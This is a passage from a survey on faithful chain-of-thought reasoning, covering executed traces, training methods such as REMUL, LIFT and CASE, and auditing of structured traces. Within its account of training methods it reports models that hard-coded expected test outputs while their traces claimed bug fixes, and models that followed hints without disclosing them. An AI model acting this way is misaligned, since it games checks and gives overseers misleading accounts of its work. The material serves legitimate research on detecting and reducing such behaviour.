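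A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have copied something from the edit. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a navigation model whose score fell from 72% to 12% when the experimenters replaced its reasoning. The model could have been picking up phrases like "turn right" without following the argument, so the experimenters tested for this with a second intervention and found a similar drop. Code traces need the same check when the edited value is also the value the program returns. Rubrics carry less risk of copying, because the total usually doesn't appear among the marks.

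Running each edit with and without the original question would resolve much of the uncertainty. If a model can't total the edited marks even when the student's essay is hidden, the problem is arithmetic. If it gets the total right with the essay hidden but wrong with it visible, the essay is overriding the marks. This comparison wouldn't show whether the model had good reason to trust the essay, but the teacher would learn whether changing a mark is enough to change the grade.

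## Making the answer follow from the trace by execution or training

If a model can ignore its own steps, a developer can have software compute the answer from those steps instead, or train the model to rely on them. Execution gives a firm but narrow guarantee, while training gives none. The benefits of training are also hard to measure, because a model can learn to do well on one test of faithfulness without depending more on its trace.

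### Programs as traces

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, late 2022) introduced program-aided reasoning, in which a model writes its steps as a Python program and a Python interpreter does the calculation. With this method Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, beat Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which reasoned in prose before answering, by 15 percentage points on the GSM8K word problems. The aim was accuracy, since an interpreter doesn't make arithmetic mistakes.

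Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the same division of labor to make explanations faithful. The model translates the question into a chain that mixes plain-language comments with code, and a deterministic program runs the code and returns the answer. In one task, the question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle, given a short story about a family. The model only has to record that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The software has a list of rules, including that a daughter's son is a grandson, and uses it to conclude that Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson.

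With Codex, this method beat ordinary chain-of-thought on nine of ten benchmarks, with relative gains ranging from 3.4% on planning to 21.4% on family relationships. Execution therefore didn't have to reduce accuracy, at least for a strong model on tasks that translate well into code.

### What execution secures

In the notation of the previous section, execution sets the answer y to C(m), the answer that the trace m implies. If someone edits the trace to m\*, the software returns C(m\*), so the intervention test can't fail. On the rubric, changing a mark always changes the grade to match.

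This doesn't explain how the model came to write m. If a model picked its marks to fit a grade it had already chosen, its trace would still execute correctly. Lyu and colleagues don't claim that the translation stage is interpretable.

The steps may also misrepresent the question. *Logic-LM* (2023), which pairs a model with logic solvers, guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The answer follows from the formulation even when the formulation is wrong, but it then answers the wrong problem. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program the same way it runs a right one, so it doesn't catch translation errors.

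Even a correct program can leave most of the problem for the model to solve. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The model supplies the densities of pears and water from memory, and the solver only compares them. If the model has the density of a pear wrong, the trace shows the false figure, but execution doesn't correct it.

The comments are meant to let people who can't program follow the reasoning, but the software runs only the code, and nothing in the main experiments forces the comments to match it. A comment could describe subtracting a discount while the line below adds it. The answer would still be guaranteed to follow from the code, which these readers can't check, but not from the comments.

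### Solving the problem before writing the program

Many current models reason at length before they write a program, and can solve the problem themselves in the process. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 2,000 outputs from three larger models, including Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, on scheduling, logic-grid and block-stacking problems. They told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of the traces the model tried out or ruled out values for the unknowns, and usually it reached a complete answer.

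Most of this effort was wasted, because the program then searched for the answer again. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took over some or all of the answer from the reasoning:

- 47 simply printed it;
- 88 fixed some of its decisions in advance and searched for the rest;
- 28 searched in an order, or with a preference, that led to it.

When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, all 19 programs that just printed it failed, while programs that searched independently found the right answer in 32% of 84 cases. When the answer in the reasoning was right, all 26 printing programs passed, so checking outputs would not have revealed that they computed nothing. Most of the printing programs came from one model on one task, and a model classified the programs, so the 9% is a rough estimate. These cases still show that running a program can produce an answer that the program did not compute.

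Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. Replacing the values in the problem with placeholders, and giving the program the real values when it ran, removed 97% of the behavior with no loss of accuracy. Presumably this worked because a model can't solve a problem without seeing its values.

The same idea might help with rubrics. If the model doesn't know the weights when it marks the criteria, it can't choose marks that add up to a particular grade. But it still has to see the student's essay, so its general impression could lead it to mark too generously.

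### Training small models to write computation graphs

Small models need more help to write executable traces. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to write computation graphs. Each node in a graph is either a number from the problem or an operation on earlier nodes. If three cars are in a car park and two more arrive, the graph might be:

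```
[{"id": "cars", "type": "const", "value": 3},
 {"id": "arrivals", "type": "const", "value": 2},
 {"id": "total", "type": "op", "op": "add",
  "inputs": ["cars", "arrivals"]}]
```

Software works through the nodes in order and takes the value of the last one, here 5, as the answer.

Training has two stages. The model first learns from reference graphs, which GPT-4o wrote for the mathematics problems. Senatorov and colleagues kept only graphs that gave the right answer and ended in an operation, because a graph could otherwise consist of some unused steps followed by the answer as a constant. The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method in which the model writes 16 graphs for each problem and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The score for an arithmetic problem is a sum of rewards:

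| Reward | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Form | −2 or 2 | Whether the output is valid JSON with the required fields |
| Correctness | −2 to 3 | Whether the executed graph gives the right answer, with partial credit within 20% |
| Overlap | −2 upwards | How many values in the graph also appear in the reference graph |
| Stated answer | −2 to 3 | Whether an answer the model writes after the graph is right |
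| Agreement | −2 to 3 | Whether that written answer equals the executed result, right or wrong |

The last two apply only in separate runs that test faithfulness. In the main runs, the answer comes from executing the graph, and the model doesn't write one. For proofs, the content rewards are for choosing the same facts as the reference proof and connecting them in the same way.

The overlap reward is meant to discourage shortcuts, but it seems to have made no difference to accuracy. Qwen3-4B scored 44.0% on one arithmetic task without it and 43.9% with it. Removing either the form reward or the correctness reward lowered the score by a little over one point, which is close to the variation between training runs.

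### Where graphs help and where they don't

Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Task | Prose, supervised | Prose, reinforcement learning | Graph, supervised | Graph, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM (generated word problems with irrelevant details) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| ProofWriter (proofs from stated facts and rules) | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Entailment (proofs in school science) | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
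| GSM8k+ (word problems with redefined arithmetic) | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The second stage improved the graphs on every task, most of all on iGSM and ProofWriter. Their advantage over supervised prose is less clear on iGSM, where it was only 1 to 3 points for Llama 3.2 3B, Falcon 3 3B and Qwen3-4B. Nearly all of the average lead there comes from Gemma 2 2B, which scored 0.21 with prose and 0.57 with graphs. The advantage is more convincing on ProofWriter, where all four models gained 7 to 17 points.

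The low scores for prose with reinforcement learning are weak evidence about prose itself. Training rewarded that version for its final answer and format, but the proof tasks give credit only when the whole proof matches the reference. That version also seems to have had no supervised training before reinforcement learning.

Graphs are shorter than the prose models write after reinforcement learning, but not always shorter than prose from supervised training. On iGSM, Qwen3-4B used about 230 tokens for a graph, 1,420 for prose after reinforcement learning, and 110 for prose after supervised training.

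On MATH, graphs averaged 0.19, lower than even the 0.26 averaged by models trained to answer without reasoning. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many of these problems before. Their audit places another problem from the same set before each problem, which usually makes unfamiliar text easier to predict but can make memorized text harder to predict. On MATH, it flagged 46% of problems for Qwen3-4B and 15% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predates the benchmark.

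Memory is probably part of the explanation, but the format looks like a serious problem too. The published instructions allow only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and remainders. None of these operations solves an equation or works through the cases in a counting problem. The model has to do that before it writes the graph, and it has nowhere to write the working. Answer-only schemas had the same problem, but here the graph looks like a full record of the reasoning.

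On GSM8k+, 72% to 87% of failures were content errors (wrong operations or formulas), and at most 7% were invalid graphs. Gemma 2 2B was the exception on harder tasks. On iGSM, 94% of its failures were invalid graphs, which a mask could remove.

### Whether the stated answer follows the graph

For the faithfulness test, the models wrote an answer after the graph, and the experimenters edited the graph as Somov and colleagues had done with rubrics. (Somov is also an author of this study.) The scores below are the share of responses in which the stated answer matched the graph both before and after the edit:

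| Task | Prompted with examples | Graph, supervised | Graph, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM | 2.1% | 44.0% | 48.2% |
| ProofWriter | 28.8% | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| MATH | 1.7% | 21.4% | 40.2% |
| GSM8k+ | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Senatorov and colleagues conclude that editing the graph changes the answer more reliably after reinforcement learning. The separate scores for MATH suggest otherwise:

| Model and training | Matched before the edit | Matched after the edit | Matched both times |
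|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 35% | 45% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, both stages | 88% | 47% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 54% | 52% | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B, both stages | 69% | 54% | 38% |

Training with the agreement reward made the models much better at what it rewards, stating an answer that matches their own graph, but hardly better at following an edited graph. Of the responses that matched before the edit, the share that also matched afterwards fell from 52% to 48% for Llama and from 56% to 55% for Qwen. The same thing happened to both models on iGSM. Preference training on rubrics had a similar result in the previous section, so rewarding agreement seems to mostly improve self-consistency.

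Making the answer agree with the trace can also make the answer less accurate. When Qwen3-4B had only examples in the prompt, its executed graphs were right on 14% of MATH problems, but its stated answers were right on 89%. Training brought the two into agreement largely by making the stated answers much worse, and both were then right about 30% of the time.

None of this affects the main system, where software runs the graph and ignores anything the model writes about the result. It matters when a product shows the graph beside an answer the model wrote, and a user assumes the answer came from the graph.

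### When the operators change meaning

GSM8k+ shows how much the two answers can differ. Senatorov and colleagues took GSM8K problems and gave each its own definitions of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in the prompt. If "+" means "add the two numbers and subtract 2", the graph for the car park stays the same but gives 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 instead of 5.

Executing Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right answer 44.3% of the time, but the model's stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time, and 42.0% of them matched the answers to the original problems instead. In the car park example, the model would write a correct graph from which software would compute 3, but the model would give 5 as its answer.

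Senatorov and colleagues take this as evidence that the model recalls memorized answers by a route that bypasses the graph. Their audit suggests that GSM8K was in the training data. But reading the graph and adding normally also gives 5, so the model may have used its graph and ignored the new definitions. That would explain why the 42.0% is so close to the 44.3%, since a correct graph gives the original answer under ordinary arithmetic. It would also explain the intervention score of zero, because the test counts an answer as following the graph only if it uses the new definitions.

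Editing the graphs would help to settle this. If someone changes the 3 to a 10 and the model outputs 12, it is doing ordinary arithmetic on the graph, but if it still outputs 5, it is getting the answer from somewhere else. The published scores don't distinguish between these cases.

Either way, only the executed answer is useful here. The task favors execution, though, because the correct graph is the same whatever the operators mean. The model can write the graph without reading their definitions, whereas a model reasoning in prose has to do unfamiliar arithmetic at every step.

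### Training a trace that other models can follow

Execution needs a trace that software can run. Most reasoning isn't like that, so other researchers have tried to make models' answers depend more on traces written in ordinary prose.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REMUL. A "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer. Software cuts the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three "listener" models each continue from every cut. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, up to nine points. A separate round of supervised training on the answers alone then restores accuracy.

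The speakers were Qwen3-14B and the similarly sized Phi-4-reasoning-plus, both above the limit for small models used here. On four sets of reasoning problems, Qwen3-14B changed as follows:

| Training of Qwen3-14B | Average accuracy | Admits following a hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Listener reward, then answers (REMUL) | 53.0% | 68.4% |
| Reward for admitting hints | 46.4% | 78.4% |

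The second measure is the planted-hint test described earlier, limited to cases in which the hint changed the model's answer.

In the last row, rewarding a model directly for admitting hints produced by far the largest gain on that measure. But the same model became less sensitive to mistakes inserted into its trace, on all four problem sets, and better able to answer from a truncated trace. It learned to mention hints without relying more on its reasoning. REMUL improved on all three tests overall without being trained on any of them, which is better evidence of a general effect.

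The gain in admitted hints is small, though, at 2.5 points, and one of the four problem sets has only 120 questions, of which only those with changed answers count. Results also depended on the training data. When Sivakumaran and colleagues trained on one set of logic problems and tested on the same kind, the trained model was nearly 8 points more accurate than the untrained one but admitted hints slightly less often.

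The listener reward also has a conceptual weakness, because listeners see the question and may all answer an easy one correctly whatever the trace contains. The reward then shows that others could get from the trace to the answer, but not that the speaker did. In Jia and colleagues' terms, this is closer to sufficiency than necessity.

### Training on disrupted steps

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, start from interventions. They replace one step of a trace with an irrelevant fact from the same broad subject, written in the same style, and let the model continue. Each step gets the score

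s = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′),

where q is the question, r the original trace, r′ the disrupted one, and a the original answer. A score of 0 means that the disruption made no difference, and a score of 1 means that it made the original answer about 2.7 times less likely. They keep disrupted traces with scores from 0.5 to 8, since higher scores tend to indicate gibberish, and train the model on what it wrote after the replaced step. Traces with higher scores get more weight.

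The models are small: Mistral 7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. Average scores rose on every benchmark, compared with versions trained only for accuracy:

| Model | Word problems (GSM8K), score | GSM8K, accuracy | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA), score | StrategyQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
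| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

A score of 0.58 indicates modest dependence, equivalent to cutting an answer's probability from 99% to about 55%. Before training, though, the yes-or-no answers hardly depended on the steps.

Swaroop and colleagues report two further measures that the training didn't target directly. One replaces a step but keeps all the later ones, and the other deletes everything from a given step onwards. Both improved for every model and benchmark. This is a useful check, but all three measures track how far the probability of the original answer falls, so a model that is easier to disturb would score better on all of them. An irrelevant fact also doesn't imply any particular new answer, so the test can show that a step matters but not that the answer changes in the right way.

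The training teaches the model to carry on from an irrelevant statement, which may be a bad habit, since a careful reasoner would notice the statement and start again. To protect accuracy, some disrupted traces in the training data end with the correct answer, which rewards the model for being right in spite of its reasoning. The published results show that these two pressures conflict. When Qwen3-8B was trained with no weight on correct answers, it scored 3.14 on word problems, but its accuracy fell to 39%. With the recommended weight, it scored 1.33 and its accuracy was 87%.

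The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy overall, but Mistral's 9-point drop on word problems is too large for the stated margins of error to explain. The researchers warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is, and recommend an independent check in safety-critical uses.

### Hiding the question from the answer

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines training with a change to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw information from earlier tokens. The model can attend to the question while it reasons but not while it writes the answer, so the answer can draw on the question only through the trace.

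They prepare the model for this with four kinds of training example:

- ordinary questions with a trace and an answer;
- the same questions with a trace that argues for a different answer, which the model has to give;
- questions with a misleading hint added, where the trace and answer stay the same;
- traces with the question removed.

In the last three, the model learns only from the answer, so it doesn't learn to write false reasoning.

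Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For Llama on hard school science questions, they also tested each half of the method alone:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | Sensitivity to replacing the trace with dots | Sensitivity to swapping the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2% | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Training only | 88.8% | 0.14 | 0.19 |
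| Blocked attention only | 84.4% | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Both | 86.8% | 0.62 | 0.01 |

A faithful model should score high on the first kind of sensitivity and low on the second, because the swap leaves the trace unchanged.

Most of the benefit came from blocking attention, but the scores for this method need careful interpretation. A model that can see neither the question nor any reasoning has to guess among the answer options, so its answer will often change. If it can't see the question, it will also rarely react to a new one. These results confirm that the block works as designed, but not that the model has learned anything. Evidence of learning isn't needed, because the block stays in place when people use the model. Keeping the block in place also explains why the benefit carried over so well to new datasets.

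Wang and colleagues acknowledge that information about the question can still leak into the answer. The network attends to the question while building its internal representation of each trace token, so the answer can draw on those representations for facts that the words of the trace may never mention. Blocking the answer's attention to the question therefore makes the answer depend on the network's representations of the trace, which isn't quite the same as depending on the text a person reads. Removing the question entirely would prevent this, but in their tests it worsened both accuracy and faithfulness scores.

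The method also worked less well on true-or-false questions, where the model must still see the statement it is judging. On these questions, Llama's sensitivity to a swapped question rose from 0.38 to 0.48.

Accuracy was higher than the original model's in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and one point lower in the other. Some of the improvement probably comes from the training traces, which a much larger DeepSeek model wrote.

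### Changing where the model learns from

Jia and colleagues also train models, but they leave the rewards alone and change how reinforcement learning updates the model. Ordinary updates can strengthen any route that led to a reward, including the shortcut from prompt to answer. Jia and colleagues tried four ways of weakening that shortcut:

- an update mask blocks attention from answer to prompt while the update is calculated;
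- a gradient mask leaves the calculation unchanged but stops learning through those connections;
- a trace-only gradient lets only the positions in the trace shape the update;
- adversarial training distorts the model's representation of the prompt, so that relying on it pays less.

All of these apply only during training, and the finished model can read the prompt normally.

In one test, Gemma 3 1B solved arithmetic problems whose prompts included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to copy the guess and rarely mentioned it. All four changes made it mention the guess far more often. To check whether the answer depended on what the trace said, Jia and colleagues altered the guess in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, the prompt's effect increasingly outweighed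 the trace's. The two masks and the trace-only gradient prevented this, and the trace-only gradient also clearly improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

In a second test, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing visible tests. Every version learned to cheat with a table of the expected outputs, and only about a third of the programs passed hidden tests. After ordinary training, the traces described bug fixes and almost never included the table. Three of the four changes, all but the gradient mask, made the table appear in the trace much more often, but none stopped the cheating. A reviewer could also find the table in the finished program, so disclosure in the trace is more useful in the arithmetic test, where the final answer is just a number.

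The third test is the best evidence of a general effect, because Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems without hints and given misleading hints only afterwards. On problems without hints, training with the trace-only gradient produced the same accuracy as ordinary training. Both versions of the model followed wrong hints about equally often, but ordinary training made the model steadily less likely to show this in its trace. With the trace-only gradient, the hint appeared in roughly 90% of the traces where the model followed it.

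Jia and colleagues' main measures compare how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the trace. These also improved, but they are close to what the training manipulates, so the hint tests deserve more weight. The measures can also mislead, since one that removed the model's access to the trace ranked two models in the opposite order from judges who checked whether the traces admitted using a hint.

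The computing resources needed for the two masks grow with the square of the text's length, which made the masks impractical to run on the 7-billion-parameter model. The trace-only gradient avoids this problem.

REMUL, LIFT, CASE and the information-flow methods all work on free prose, where no rule determines what the answer should be after someone edits the trace. Their tests can therefore show that an answer became more sensitive to the trace, or that the trace revealed more, but rarely that the answer changed correctly. Senatorov and colleagues had such a rule, and found that training improved agreement without making the models follow edits more often. Running these four methods on rubrics or graphs would show whether they do better.

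## Auditing structured traces with programs and statistics

An audit checks finished traces for departures from a required procedure or for signs of likely error. Unlike execution and training, it doesn't change how the system reaches its answers. Because it runs after the model has finished, unlike a validator in a retry loop, it can compare each trace with thousands of others. Audits need few resources once the steps are named, but the main audit described here misses about four in five wrong answers.

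### Traces that look like program logs

Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning as if it were logging the function calls of a Python program. Each step has a name from a short list for the task, followed by its inputs and its output. For a simplified, made-up medical score, a trace in this style might be:

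```
find_rules("stroke score") -> ["age 65 or over: 1",
                               "earlier stroke: 2",
                               "diabetes: 1"]
evaluate_rule("age 65 or over: 1", notes) -> 1
evaluate_rule("earlier stroke: 2", notes) -> 0
evaluate_rule("diabetes: 1", notes) -> 1
add([1, 0, 1]) -> 2
```

The model writes both these calls and their outputs. No program runs the calls, and the "evaluate_rule" function doesn't exist. The trace therefore lacks the guarantee that execution would give, but it can include steps that are hard to program, such as deciding whether a doctor's notes describe an earlier stroke.

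The format comes from *Watch Your Steps* (2024), which used worked examples in the prompt to get models to write it. It also had models carry out single steps in isolation, so that a step could not draw on anything outside its stated inputs. Instead of prompting for the format, Leng and colleagues trained the model to write it, first with supervised training on example traces and then with reinforcement learning.

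On MedCalcV2 Rules, where a model applies a medical scoring rule to a patient's notes, the model with structured traces scored 43.2%, and one with equivalent training but free-text traces scored 38.4%. The fixed format didn't lower accuracy here, although it often did for models that weren't trained in it. The structured model still got most of the questions wrong, so an easy way to find its wrong answers would be valuable.

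### Written audits

A written audit is a query that someone who knows the task writes in advance. For the scoring rules, one such query checks whether the trace contains exactly one evaluation step per rule. The example above lists three rules and evaluates three. If the model had skipped diabetes, the counts would differ and the audit would flag the trace. The check requires a few lines of code and no medical knowledge. If the trace were free prose, another model would first have to identify where each step begins and ends.

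In Leng and colleagues' test, 14.0% of traces failed this audit. Accuracy was 21% among the failures and 47% among the passes. If the audit covered every trace, then out of 1,000 traces:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 111 | 29 | 140 |
| Passed | 456 | 404 | 860 |
| Total | 567 | 433 | 1,000 |

The assumption looks safe, because the table implies an overall accuracy of 43.3%, almost the same as the reported 43.2%.

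About 79% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 57% of all answers. A reviewer with time to read 140 traces would find 111 wrong answers by reading the flagged ones and about 79 by picking at random. That makes the audit worthwhile, since it takes just a few lines of code. But it flags 111 of the 567 wrong answers, about a fifth, and answers that pass are only slightly more likely to be right than answers overall (47% compared with 43%).

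Leng and colleagues tried discarding flagged traces and sampling new ones, but found no significant gain over a single greedy answer. A possible reason, based on the table, is that the audit accepts 80% of wrong answers as well as 93% of right ones. Under the retry formula from earlier, even with unlimited retries only 47% of accepted answers would be correct, a gain of less than four points. The gain would be smaller still if the flagged questions are harder than average.

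### An audit that half the traces fail

Another written audit, which checks the arithmetic, flagged 49% of traces, but their answers were no less accurate than the rest. Leng and colleagues attribute this to the tolerance in how the benchmark scores answers. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), which examines the benchmark behind these tasks, gives the tolerance as 5% in either direction. Suppose a model divides 72 by 1.68² to get a patient's body mass index and writes 25.3 instead of 25.5. The audit is right to flag the error, but the answer is within 1% of the true value, so it counts as correct.

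This explanation is plausible. A program could test it by correcting each sum, carrying the correction through the later steps, and flagging only traces whose final answer changes by more than 5%. If most of the 49% then passed, rounding would be the cause. If many still failed, the model was presumably getting its answers some other way, and identifying how would require interventions on the trace. The revised audit would also be more useful in practice, because a 1% error is harmless in most calculations but can change a score by a whole point if it moves a value across a cutoff.

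The measured value of any audit also depends on the answer key. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* checked all 55 of the benchmark's calculators against clinical sources and found errors in the implementations. Flagging a trace for using the wrong formula could look like a false alarm if the key contains the same mistake.

### Typicality audits

Written audits find only the problems that someone thought to look for. A typicality audit instead flags unusual traces. It reduces each trace to its sequence of step names, fits a probability model to many such sequences, and flags those with a low probability. Leng and colleagues report that such audits can also flag probable errors.

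The simplest model of this type assumes that each step name depends only on the one before it:

P(trace) = P(n₁) · P(n₂ | n₁) · … · P(n_T | n_{T−1}),

where n₁ to n_T are the names. Suppose that "evaluate_rule" follows "find_rules" 98% of the time, and that another "evaluate_rule" follows an "evaluate_rule" 70% of the time. A trace that jumps from finding the rules straight to adding up the points would then look very odd, and it deserves a second look. Longer traces have lower probabilities simply because they multiply more terms, so the audit should compare averages per step, or traces of similar length.

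This simple version can't replace the written audit. A model that skips the diabetes rule writes two evaluation steps instead of three, which removes one factor of 0.7 and makes the whole trace more probable. The probability model uses step names but not the list of rules, so it can't detect that a step is missing. Richer probability models could do better, but even then, an unusual patient may need an unusual sequence of steps, and a mistake that a small language model makes constantly will look typical. Fitting the probability model only to traces with right answers would help keep common mistakes from looking typical.

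*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, which are models that act through tools such as search engines and databases. It uses only positive examples to build a compact finite-state machine that records which steps directly follow which. Each machine takes milliseconds to build, and the paper uses these machines to predict failures and stop failing runs early.

### Comparing a trace with a known solution

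A program can compare a trace with the correct procedure for a task if that procedure is known. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) proposes this for medical calculations. It checks the formula, the values taken from the notes, the arithmetic and the final answer, in that order, and a step can count as correct only if the previous one was. The probability that all four are correct is the product of four conditional probabilities, so a model that passes each check 90% of the time after passing the earlier ones passes all four only about 66% of the time. The breakdown also shows which step to fix first.

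In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) chose eight tasks with standard solving procedures, such as counting items, factorizing numbers and listing every distinct ordering of a list. Their prompts require a fixed notation for each step, so simple string-matching programs can compare a trace with a software-generated reference trace. They call a trace systematic if it makes only legal moves, reaches a solution and contains nothing superfluous.

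They sort failures into eight types, including stepping outside the problem, skipping part of the search, repeating the same steps and stating a conclusion that doesn't match the trace. They call the last an "unfaithful conclusion", though in the terms used here it is a failure of self-consistency. In one of their examples, a model played the 24 game, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, it repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). The audit correctly flags the repeated attempts, even though the answer is correct.

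Lu and colleagues argue that such lapses matter even when the answers are good, because the damage may show only on harder problems. They model a search that needs d yes-or-no decisions to reach any of m solutions, where q is the probability of not dropping a needed branch at each decision. The chance of success is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95 and five solutions, success is 99% at depth 10 and 52% at depth 40. Someone who tested only the shallow problems would think the model had mastered the task. The formula assumes that the model loses each solution independently, which isn't quite true when solutions share branches, but success still falls with depth.

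They illustrate the eight types of failure with examples, but their experiment across models measures only how many distinct orderings of a list each model found. All six models, from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to OpenAI's o3, found a smaller share of the orderings as the total grew, and the smaller models declined sooner. The smaller models were also limited to 32,768 tokens, which may partly explain their earlier decline.

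### Right answers from the wrong inputs

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) report the most complete audit of this kind in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained 124-million-parameter models on iGSM, the generated word problems mentioned earlier. The generator keeps a graph of which quantities depend on which, so a program can check that each step uses exactly the inputs it should, as well as checking syntax and arithmetic.

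Checking a trace against the graph can reveal errors that checking only the numbers would miss. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A step that should add the number of glands to another organ count might add the number of manatees instead, and the total would still be right because both numbers are 21.

The models learned from perfect traces for problems of up to 15 operations, and the test then went further:

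| Operations needed | Answers that are right | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share of those invalid traces that only the comparison with the problem catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51% |

At 23 operations, nearly a third of the right answers had an invalid trace. The arithmetic check caught none of these traces. Most of the others were impossible to parse. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found a similar pattern in maze planning, where the link between valid traces and correct solutions weakened as the problems got harder.

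The published counts also show a limit on how well this audit detects errors. Of 4,096 problems with 23 operations, 1,626 had a right answer and a valid trace, so at most 2,470 traces were invalid. Of these, 750 had right answers, so at most 70% of flagged answers were wrong. Some of the 750 were probably lucky, since answering 0 every time would score about 15%. Still, a flag doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, even when the audit uses the full dependency graph. Answers that pass can also be wrong, because the checker ignores which operation combines the inputs and can therefore pass a trace that multiplies where it should add.

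Sometimes nearly all of a language model's correct answers fail such a test. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gives language models small logic programs in which "not" can have several meanings, and specifies which one to use. Under the "skeptical" meaning, a statement follows if it holds in every stable model of the program. A stable model is roughly a set of conclusions that supports itself. Some programs have no stable model, so every statement follows trivially. A language model that doesn't notice this can chain the rules together in the ordinary way and reach the same answer. The required reasoning supported only 1 of 23 correct skeptical answers from a Qwen model and none of 25 from Llama 3.

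### Auditing what agents do

Agents give an auditor more reliable evidence than written reasoning alone, because software can log a tool call independently of what the model writes about it. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both gave the same correct answer, but one never made the required calls to retrieve the code. A rule about the order of events, such as "retrieve before answering", distinguishes the two runs without a judging model.

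Many procedures apply only in certain cases. For example, a refund might need a manager's approval only above $100. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies which obligations a query activates and compares them with the trace. Singh and colleagues planted structural failures in a controlled set of procedures. Models used as judges missed many of these failures, while ContractEval found all of them when it had reference graphs of the expected and actual steps. This perfect score is partly a result of the test's design, since the planted failures are differences between the two graphs. When a language model had to extract the graphs, the method kept much of its power but became sensitive to calibration. Singh and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee compliance.

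Even when every step matches, an audit that compares steps doesn't check their content. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that such audits can confirm that an agent called the right tools in the right order, but not that it told the customer the truth about what it found.

### TRACE and other typed records

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a much more ambitious record, a schema of 33 fields for a single claim. The fields cover the type of claim, its premises and unstated assumptions, the evidence, the objections, the tests the claim failed, what is missing and the verdict. The central rule is that every lasting change, such as saving a memory or approving a plan, requires a record with a verdict. Records are append-only, so a correction creates a new revision and leaves the old one in place. A program that reads an incomplete record must not treat it as approval.

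Their worked example is the claim that schools should fund music lessons because students who take them score higher in math. The record splits this into three claims. The correlation is provisionally accepted, the causal claim is deferred until someone supplies better evidence, such as a randomized study, and the recommendation is rejected because it depends on the causal claim. This analysis is sensible, and a program could act on it more easily than on a paragraph of prose.

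But TRACE is a proposal, unlike the audits that Leng's and Puduppully's groups tested. Chang and Chang make no claim about performance, leave the main experiment to future work, and list results that would count against the design, such as a single model call writing records as good as those from their eight-stage process at similar cost. They also acknowledge that the checks test whether fields are consistent, not whether they are true, so a model that invents its evidence could pass them all. Small models would also have trouble with the 33 fields, since some struggle with four and Fan's tests found that accuracy fell as schemas grew.

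An append-only rule also depends on whoever stores the records following it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing systems, found that protection against later tampering was the least developed feature of the systems it reviewed. This may not matter to a company that audits its own traces, but an outside auditor has to trust the company that supplies them.

### What a failed audit establishes

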